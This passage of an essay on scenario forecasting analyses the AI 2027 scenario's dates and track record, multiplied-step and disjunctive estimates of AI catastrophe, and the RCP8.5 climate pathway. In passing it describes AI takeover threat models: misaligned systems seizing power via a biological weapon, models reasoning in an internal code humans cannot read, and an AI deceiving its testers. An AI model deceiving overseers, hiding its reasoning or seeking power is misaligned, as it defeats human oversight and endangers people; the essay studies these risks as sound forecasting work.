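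The same rule can distort dates. If five steps have to happen one after another, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking eight, an author who gives every step its most likely length writes a story that lasts ten months. The chance that all five steps go that quickly is less than 8%. The most likely total is 22 months, with two slow steps, and this is also the average. Delays add up like this because a step that normally takes two months can finish at most two months early, while a war or a chip shortage can delay it by years.

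AI 2027 partly avoids this problem because its year came from Kokotajlo's forecast for the whole process, not from adding up the most likely length of each step. But a story set in the most likely year, with nothing going wrong, will usually look too fast in hindsight, even to someone who agrees with the team about everything.

### Which outcome is likeliest depends on the grain

"The most likely outcome" can also mislead when the outcomes are an AI's possible goals. Suppose an expert thinks the first superintelligent system has a 70% chance of being misaligned and a 30% chance of being aligned. She then splits the misaligned case by specific goal, and the likeliest goal gets 15%. The most probable item on her list is now "aligned", at 30%, although she thinks misalignment is more than twice as likely.

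She can reverse the result by splitting the aligned outcome as well. She might give 12% to an aligned system that obeys its company's executives, 10% to one that obeys a government and 8% to one that obeys some wider public. The misaligned goal with 15% then ranks first. Her beliefs about the world haven't changed, only how finely she divides the outcomes.

The AI 2027 team first decided that misalignment was more likely than not in the circumstances it described, and then picked one of the most likely specific goals. That order makes sense because readers care much more about whether the system is misaligned than about exactly which goal it has. But readers can't see that order in the finished story. Those who see only the specific goal may reject the whole scenario as absurdly precise, or may come to expect that goal.

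The length of a scenario's time steps also affects which events it includes. Suppose there are 20 possible breakthroughs in AI design, each with a 1% chance of arriving in any given month. The chance that none arrives in a month is 82%, so a writer who picks the most likely outcome each month never includes one. Over two years, the chance of at least one is more than 99%. A realistic two-year scenario therefore has to include a breakthrough, even though any particular one is unlikely.

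AI 2027 includes several breakthroughs, among them a new kind of memory and a way for models to reason in an internal code that people cannot read. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, likens them to Star Trek's "positronic brain". He correctly notes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the story does not explain how anyone would build them. That is a good reason to doubt these particular breakthroughs, but not much evidence about whether some breakthrough would arrive in the same period.

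Lifland applies this reasoning to the race ending. He thinks a takeover is "overdetermined" once misaligned systems run everything and everyone defers to them, and that the biological weapon is just the mechanism the team chose to write down. If he is right, showing that the weapon is implausible would hardly lower the probability of the ending. But his claim needs its own argument, because the scenario describes only one route to takeover.

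### Two lines of criticism

Marcus's main complaint is that the story gives no likelihoods for itself or for any alternative. He compares its effect to the Linda problem and says that it uses narrative technique in place of forecasting. He has a fair point about the lack of alternatives for everything before the vote. The complaint is less fair to the dates, since the team published probabilities for those. Marcus himself calls the forecast of superhuman coding thoughtful, and notes that only one of its three forecasters (one of them a team) was even 50% confident that such coding would arrive by 2027. That fact is in the appendix, but the main text reads as if the matter were settled.

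He then multiplies the probabilities of eight steps, at 5% each, and concludes that the chance of the darker ending is practically zero. This kind of estimate has its own problems. He also predicted that AI agents able to help seriously with AI research would stay in the demonstration phase for years. They did not, as the figures below show, although he was right that they would not be "great" at it by the end of 2025.

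The second line of criticism concerns the model behind the dates. The model started from an AI's *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks, in hours of human work, that it completes at a given success rate. These measurements came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The team extrapolated the growth in time horizon to the point where an AI could do a programmer's whole job. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth.

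In the faster version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), which puts an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a curve that began at 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes would reach infinity on the same day. Critics who worked through the code objected that the team had fixed the 10% without allowing for uncertainty and had given little reason for choosing this curve out of the many that grow faster than exponentially.

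Lifland replies that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because no task would be too long for an AI that beats the best humans at essentially every task. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so this is a reasonable argument that the curve has to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when. To estimate that, Lifland drew on his sense of how much harder it is to get from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from hundred-year to five-hundred-year ones, and gave some weight to past data. He describes the method's two biggest limitations as the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and disagreement over how long a horizon full automation requires. In the August update, the team moved most of its weight to other methods.

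Before critics examined the model, readers saw impressive graphs but could not easily tell how much of the date came from intuition. One graph also showed a curve that did not match the model. The critics showed that the model supported 2027 less than it seemed to, but not that 2027 was too early.

### The scenario against events

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first nine months with what had happened. They found that most of the descriptions were on schedule and that the numbers had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Some were well behind and others slightly ahead:

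| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the coding time horizon | Pace of the model's central path | 1.04 times that pace |
| The same growth, against the curve on the published graph | Pace of the wrongly drawn curve | 0.66 times that pace |

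The last two rows compare the same measurements with two curves, one from the model and one from the faulty graph. Depending on the curve, the scenario looks either about right or roughly 50% too fast. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method: averaging over categories of prediction gives 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. With more data, the team put the overall figure at about 75% in July 2026 and between 70% and 90% in August.

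The team converts a pace into dates by dividing the months from publication to each scenario event by that pace. In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

The story's political predictions were less accurate. In its mid-2026, the Chinese government recognizes AI's importance, merges the country's AI projects and concentrates computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records this as a miss. It counts public concern about AI, as measured by one survey, as the team's largest error, though the team now doubts that the survey was a good choice. Other details were accurate, such as the lag of China's best models behind America's.

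The team's own forecasts have moved back and forth in the meantime:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | About 2031 | Rapid self-improvement (Kokotajlo); broadly superhuman AI (Lifland) |
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated coder |
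| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give the April 2026 figures in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing faster growth in coding ability and the rapid spread of coding agents. The milestone in the last row is harder than the one above it because a superhuman AI researcher has to replace the whole research staff, not just the programmers.

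The jump in November was caused by METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, was running at about twice its earlier rate (possible range 1.3 to 3 times), with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but also that Anthropic had redacted part of the report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put actual progress five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the probability of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people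 are starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. In August the team admitted that it had never been clear about this. Its supplementary material had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters had assumed that there would be none. A reader of the 2025 scenario could not have known whether "2027" allowed for a slowdown.

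### Agreement between methods

In August, Kokotajlo predicted when the automated coder would arrive in three ways, using time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. All three gave almost the same date. A fourth method, which assumed that events would unfold at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, gave a roughly similar date. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

The three methods were not independent, though. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs to all of them, and the team conceded that it might have favoured guesses that confirmed its existing views. The estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive of the team's model forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was badly made, but it suggests that the methods had agreed because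 they shared assumptions.

### When early hits support the rest of the story

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review of the scenario's predictions for August 2025, found that nearly all had come true by the end of September. It concludes that dismissing such scenarios seems unwarranted, but grants that these were the easiest predictions to check. Their accuracy does not necessarily support the later chapters.

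How much the scenario's successful early predictions support its later chapters depends partly on whether people who reject those chapters would have predicted something different. Suppose there are two views of AI. On the "explosive" view, AI research starts to feed on itself and progress takes off. On the "gradual" view, it doesn't. To use invented numbers, a reader starts at 20% for the explosive view, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the predictions for 2025 had a 60% chance of coming true on the explosive view and a 50% chance on the gradual one, their success multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, and the probability rises only to 23%. The increase is small because most people expected better agents and more revenue either way.

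Now suppose that a large AI-driven speed-up by late 2026 had a 30% chance on the explosive view and 3% on the gradual one. Seeing that speed-up would multiply the odds of the explosive view by ten, raising its probability from 23% to 75%. The METR estimate is evidence of this second kind. It deserves less than full weight because the estimated range is wide and outsiders cannot see everything behind it, but it bears on the question the two views disagree about.

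A survey of forecasters overestimated 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, as AI 2027 did, so that miss hardly distinguishes the scenario from the survey. The same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while AI 2027 came close on OpenAI's. AI 2027 did better on revenue, but that shows only that its team understood the demand for AI better than most.

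It also matters whether a scenario's early part is linked to its later part, and this is where coherence can affect probability. In the eight-scenario model, learning that progress is fast raises the probability of losing control from 10.6% to 28%, because the model links the two. If a scenario's parts were unrelated, a correct early prediction would not make the later ones more probable.

AI 2027 links early automation of coding to fast progress afterward, and Lifland gives a reason for the link. If full automation of coding comes soon, it must have taken relatively little extra computing power and few new ideas. The next steps will then probably need relatively little as well, so early automation is evidence that later progress will be fast.

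OpenAI's revenue and coding test scores don't show whether a superintelligent system would value knowledge and power for their own sake, or how a committee would vote on a slowdown. For these parts of the scenario, the reader still has only the team's original judgement. A missed prediction can also make later events that are linked to it less likely. If the Chinese government has not centralised its AI projects as the scenario describes, the theft that follows becomes somewhat less likely, though China could steal a model without centralising them.

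Kokotajlo's habit of adjusting the scenario's speed makes this harder to see. If he finds that events are roughly on track, he reruns the same story faster or slower. That works well for quantities such as revenue or computing power, which can follow the same curve at a different rate, but badly for politics. A vote that the story places in late 2027 would not simply take place a year later, because the officials, companies and public mood would be different by then. Unless the forecaster says beforehand what would count as going off track, almost any course of events can pass for the same scenario at another speed.

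A forecaster's record can also lend weight to a whole scenario. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years up to 2026, and much of it came true. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. He got some timings wrong, and Astral Codex Ten notes that the rise in AI-written propaganda he expected did not happen. His record is good evidence that he can see where existing trends lead, which is the skill AI 2027 relies on up to the end of 2026. The team compares forecasting after that point to predicting how a third world war would go, and nobody has a record of doing that kind of forecasting.

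## The opposite mistake: multiplying many steps into a very small number

Gary Marcus gave each of eight steps in AI 2027's darker ending a probability of 5%. Multiplying them gives about 1 in 26 billion. The reasoning is that an AI disaster requires many uncertain steps, so it must be very improbable. The conjunction rule does apply to a story that contains all the steps, but it applies to the disaster itself only if the disaster requires every one of them. Even then, the probability is tiny only if the later steps stay doubtful once the earlier ones have happened.

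The product is also very sensitive to the number one picks for each step:

| Probability of each step | Five steps | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

No track record can show whether an unprecedented step deserves 80% or 90%, yet over ten steps that choice more than triples the answer.

### Six premises and ten steps

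Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most careful estimates of this kind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that AI systems seeking power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning a drastic loss of what humanity's future could be worth. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, did the same. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports their figures:

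| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
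| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six, multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative. The result ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six figures unchanged.

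The superforecasters gave the first three premises a 42% chance of all being true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their final estimate was far lower than his because of the last three premises, especially the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power.

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, asked about a different event. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They call such a system transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). Their ten probabilities are also conditional on the earlier steps:

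| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Doing one person's work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
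| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions do not | 95% | 0.4% |

They admit that a low answer comes partly from the method, since almost any ten probabilities multiply to a small number. They also invite readers to put in their own figures and predict that few will get above 10%. But a reader can get 12% just by giving each of the five technical steps 80% and keeping the paper's figures for regulation, war and the rest.

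Both estimates are now dated. Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT's release, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote a few months after it. The AI-driven speed-up that forecasters saw in 2026 is most relevant to the 16% step, because better software lowers the cost of running a system, as better chips do.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this style of estimate is unreliable. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance of passing the other two should have been 25%, but people betting on prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky grants that a low estimate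 in 2015 might not have been crazy, but he objects to the 25%.

His main criticism is that people set the conditional probabilities too low. They know that the estimate for each stage should assume the earlier stages succeeded, but they don't revise their picture of the world as much as they would if they had seen those stages succeed.

This can make a large difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2015 there was a one-in-three chance that the candidate was strong and had a 90% chance of passing any given stage, and a two-in-three chance that he was weak and had a 30% chance. At the start, his overall chance of passing each stage was 50%, just as Silver said, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong. Given success at every earlier stage, his chances of passing the six stages are 50%, 66%, 79%, 86%, 89% and 90%, which multiply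 to 18%. After four successes, his chance of passing both of the last two is 79%.

The coherence ratio of the six stages is therefore about 11. Multiplying their marginal probabilities treats this ratio as 1, which gives no weight to how well the stages fit together, while readers who find a story likely because its parts fit together tend to give the fit too much weight.

The same could apply to Carlsmith's fifth premise. If power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then developers have ignored or missed many warnings, and the systems are capable enough to do that damage. That world is worse at controlling AI than the one a forecaster pictures today. Carlsmith says things would look dire by then and gives 40%. The superforecasters' 5% could mean that they expect the world to recover even after that much damage, or that they never fully imagined such a world.

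A list can also include steps that the outcome does not need. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump already had enough delegates. Whether a step is necessary depends on the claim. Cheap robots matter if the claim is that AI can do nearly all jobs, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves note that cost is irrelevant to a system that needs to design a lethal weapon only once. Their 0.4% is therefore not an upper limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

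Multiplying the steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so Carlsmith says his product is a lower bound. Somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or less capable systems might seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

Yudkowsky adds that people prefer probabilities near the middle of the range, and that even 90% for a single step can sound overconfident. Each step therefore lowers the overall probability, and a motivated sceptic can keep lowering it by adding more.

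### What the charge leaves open

Yudkowsky also criticized a blog post on cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Its author, Jeff Kaufman, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote said. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he defended multiplying the steps, a method businesses use to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy. He says it works well there, and much better than guessing the final figure. Businesses can measure each step, however, which nobody can do for the loss of human control.

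Multiplying properly conditional probabilities is formally valid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)*, an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that the multiplication rule does not require the steps to be independent. It also calls the result an accounting identity rather than an estimate of risk, because the rule supplies none of the numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they considered the charge and did not make the mistake. They assumed, for example, that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world and would also face a higher risk of war.

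So the disagreement is about the numbers. Anyone who thinks 16% is too low for cheap AGI has to argue that once fast-learning AGI algorithms exist, people would soon find ways to run them cheaply. That may well be right, but calling the estimate a fallacy doesn't show it. A single overall guess isn't safer either. Carlsmith notes that reducing an argument to a few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things the conclusion requires.

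Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers for the six premises gives 0.2%, but their median answer for all six together was 1%, five times as high. This looks like the bias Yudkowsky describes, but it is weak evidence. The product of several medians need not match any one person's view, and nobody knows which of the two figures is closer to the truth.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity could avoid extinction or permanent loss of power through misaligned AI. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that researchers solve the problem if it doesn't, 60% that near misses lead people to shut the systems down, and 20% that the systems could not defeat humanity anyway.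 The catastrophe happens only if all five fail, which gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that these obstacles are unlikely to fail independently, and that the chain omits other routes, such as people using an obedient AI to kill (which the blogger had counted separately, at 8%). If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably hard, so the researchers' methods are also less likely to work. Lowering both the second 70% and the 60% to 40% raises the total from 2.6% to 7.8%. The reply also shows that multiplying many steps can produce a large risk. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, just because 99% sounds reasonable, has accepted a 63% chance of extinction.

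A long chain doesn't have to produce a small number. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), another blogger considers eleven claims, any of which, if true, would mean AI does not lead to disaster. The blogger puts the chance that all eleven are false at 42%, an average of about 92% for each. Giving 60% weight to the superforecasters' much lower figure then brings the estimate down to 17%. A year earlier, the eleven claims had given 37.5% and the final estimate was 3.4%. Nearly all of the fivefold rise came from a change in how the blogger adjusted for outside opinion.

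That adjustment is hard to justify in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from 2022 that had come due by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. This is little evidence of how accurate either group's forecasts for 2100 will be.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the institute's survey of May and June 2026, shows how much the breadth of the question matters. Experts and superforecasters think AI is more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050, but the superforecasters' median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by then was 0.88%. Many of the survey's questions also asked for forecasts under particular scenarios of AI progress, which helps to separate the risk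 due to rapid progress from other risk.

### Counting both branches

A chain of steps follows only the branch on which every step happens, while a conditional tree also counts the branches on which some steps don't. The tree starts with an ultimate question and adds earlier events that would change the answer. For each event, forecasters answer the ultimate question twice, once supposing that the event happens and once supposing that it doesn't. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, does this with four events to forecast whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100.

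Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. The catastrophe has a probability of 10% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't:

(0.20 × 10%) + (0.80 × 2%) = 3.6%

Multiplying along the "yes" branch alone gives 2% and misses nearly half of the risk. A forecaster who uses the whole tree also commits to revising the estimate in 2030, to 10% if the answer is yes or 2% if it is no. This is useful when people disagree widely, as the 22 participants did in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The concerned group gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 20%, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The conditional probabilities in a tree are still guesses, but evidence on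 some of them will arrive within a few years.

### Many routes to one outcome

The claim that developers lose control is a disjunction (an "or" claim), so it is true if any one of the routes to it happens. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) analyzes AI risk this way. The chapter considers different sizes of advantage an AI might gain, different points at which it might turn against people, several ways it could become dangerously capable or gain autonomy, and worlds with one or many such systems. Any of several combinations of these could end in disaster.

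The total depends on how far the routes overlap. Take five routes with a probability of 10% each:

- If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.
- If they always occur together, it is 10%.
- If no two can occur together, it is 50%.

Routes to a loss of control probably overlap a good deal, because they share causes such as hard technical problems and careless developers. One route may also lead into another. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala describes four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage and notes that a system could gain power gradually and then find a way to become much more powerful.

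Nate Soares (2022) reverses the sceptic's argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, claiming that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his view, someone must solve the technical problem in time, the leading organisation must recognise the solution, and governments must not get in the way. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Eli Lifland raised a similar objection to Carlsmith's premises in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that they should be framed around reaching a lasting state of safety rather than avoiding a catastrophe.

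Soares concedes that he could be making the same error in reverse, because a world competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. So however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. A reader replied that he had also left out the premise that an early rogue system would defeat us. Listing what must go right can therefore skew an estimate, just as listing what must go wrong can.

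*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing routes to an outcome introduces its own bias. Twenty independent routes at 1% each give a combined probability of 18%, while at 3% each they give 46%. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and support theory predicts that describing each route will make the outcome seem more likely.

A coherent story describes one route. Its coherence can raise the probability of that route, but the total also depends on how many other routes there are, how likely they are and how much they overlap, and the story gives little evidence about those. In the eight-scenario model, losing control has a probability of 10.6%. Proving Fast–Race–Lost, the most coherent scenario, impossible would lower that only to 6.2%. A story can bear on the total if it contains evidence about something many routes share, such as a test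 in which models hid their aims, but the test would be equally good evidence without the story.

Policymakers also need to know which routes to disaster make up the total probability. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that tighter control of the best models would help prevent some of them, while wider access would help prevent others, such as a few people using AI to seize power.

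In the model, Fast–Race–Lost with the added detail that an AI system deceived its testers has a probability of 2.8%. A reader absorbed in the story may assume that the fast race will happen and so put the headline claim, that control is lost, at 30.8%, which is about three times too high. A sceptic who multiplies the story's parts and takes the resulting 2.8% as the probability of the headline claim is nearly four times too low, because this assumes that there is no other way to lose control.

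## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities, and how to report them beside consistency

Most scenario writers choose not to give a probability, so readers supply their own. One reader puts a loss of control at 30.8%, and a sceptic puts it at 2.8%. Scenario writers have argued for decades about whether to give probabilities.

The IPCC published its emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was, and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers have to judge the likelihoods anyway, and that they will do it less well than the experts who declined to. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, which human societies don't provide.

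Taken literally, that reply would also rule out giving a probability for next year's election, yet forecasters estimate and score such probabilities all the time. The reply is more convincing as a point about track records, since nobody has one for forecasting whole centuries.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

Shell, the oil company that did much to spread scenario planning in business, did not assign probabilities to its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. Assigning probabilities requires a complete list of outcomes, and planners who look decades ahead doubt that anyone can write one, because it would have to include possibilities nobody has imagined yet.

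Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, bases an alternative to probabilities on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle asked how surprised one would be if an outcome happened, from not at all to completely. Several mutually exclusive outcomes can all be unsurprising. A planner who thinks of a fifth outcome can add it without making the other four more surprising, whereas with probabilities they would have to lower the total assigned to the other four.

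But adding detail to a story can't lower its potential surprise, because a story is at least as surprising as its most surprising part. This is a version of the conjunction rule.

A more practical worry is false precision. A figure such as 4.7% looks like a measurement even when it is somebody's hunch. Readers may also dismiss a scenario because its probability is small. A minister who sees "5%" beside a scenario may skip it, even if it would have exposed a weakness in the plan. If the possibilities are divided finely enough, every scenario on the list gets a small number.

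### The case for putting them in

The decision analysts Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable and makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to think of. A scenario therefore affects how probable readers think it is, even if it doesn't state a probability.

Uncertainty about the distant future is more a reason to give wide probability ranges than to give none, and the ranges can widen the further ahead the forecast is. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, lists factors that make emissions harder to predict further into the future, including geopolitics and the cost of new technology. If experts' estimates of an event's probability run from 1% to 30%, readers still learn that the experts disagree and that none of them expects the event.

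Decisions also imply probabilities, even when nobody writes them down. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion. It is worth buying, on average, if the probability of the loss is above 2%. A government that buys or refuses the safeguard is therefore acting as though the probability were above or below that figure, and calling the loss "plausible" doesn't help it choose. Expensive measures need a probability estimate, but some measures, such as a duty to report incidents, are cheap and useful enough in nearly every scenario that the estimate hardly matters.

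In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Rafael Ramirez and Cynthia Selin tried to resolve the opposition between the two camps, though they call their propositions tentative. Much of the opposition disappears once it is clear which claim the probability applies to. A planner may not need probabilities for the individual stories, but still needs one for the headline claim when deciding how much to spend on preventing the outcome.

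### Two meanings of "plausible"

Scenario writers who avoid probability usually offer plausibility instead. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call plausibility a central test of a scenario's quality and try to distinguish it from probability, consistency and desirability. On this view, a plausible scenario could happen given what we know, but calling it plausible does not imply any particular likelihood.

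Climate researchers now use "plausible" differently. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the scenarios that climate models will run for the IPCC's next assessment. They call an emissions path plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", which is a judgment of probability without a number.

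Any number of incompatible scenarios can be plausible if "plausible" means "could happen", but at most 20 can be plausible if it means "has a probability of at least 5%".

The second meaning also depends on how finely the scenarios are divided. With a threshold of 5%, three of the eight scenarios in the model count as plausible, and developers keep control in all three. Fast–Race–Lost and Gradual–Race–Lost fall just short, at 4.7% each. A team that kept only the plausible scenarios would therefore leave out loss of control, the risk it set out to study, although the total probability of that outcome is 10.6%.

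Van Vuuren and colleagues are open about how much judgement goes into calling a scenario plausible. Their scenarios are plausible on the assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy, which is least realistic for the scenarios with the most warming. Other researchers add the damage later. AI scenarios have hidden conditions too. For example, the forecasters for AI 2027 had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI development.

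### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-documented case of readers assigning their own probability to a scenario is RCP8.5, an emissions pathway published in 2011. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that it represented the high end of the "baseline" scenarios, those with no new climate policy. It was at about the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios available.

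That percentile meant that about nine in ten of the baseline scenarios had lower emissions. It was not a probability, because it depended on which scenarios modellers had chosen to publish. It was still a clear enough sign that RCP8.5 was an extreme case, but this was lost when climate scientists took the pathway from energy modellers. The two groups communicated badly, and many people came to present the pathway as where the world was heading. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) found that scientific and popular writing had widely described RCP8.5 as business as usual.

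Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Besides exaggerating fears, this confusion inflates the credit given to policy and technology. Someone who assumes the world was on the RCP8.5 path will credit them with lowering expected warming in 2100 by 1.7°C. Measured from the average baseline scenario, the reduction is about 0.7°C, according to Hausfather and colleagues, who stress that nobody knows the true baseline.

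In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues declared the most extreme emissions pathway implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies, and recent emissions had grown more slowly. President Trump responded "GOOD RIDDANCE", as quoted in Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, and said the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. If the pathway had carried a label such as "we think emissions this high have a one-in-ten chance", it would have been clear that its authors expected lower emissions, and the accusation would have been harder to make.

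Such a label might not have prevented the misreading, since the AI 2027 team published probabilities for its dates and many readers still took "2027" as the forecast. A probability has to appear next to the claim it applies to, where someone quoting the scenario will see it.

RCP8.5 also shows why a scenario's headline claim needs its own probability. Its emissions path is now implausible, but very high warming isn't, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than the central estimate assumes. Hausfather and colleagues put median warming in 2100 at 2.8°C in the new medium scenario, which follows current policies, with about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. In the new high scenario, the median is 3.3°C and the range reaches 4.4°C. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* also warns that more than 4°C remains possible.

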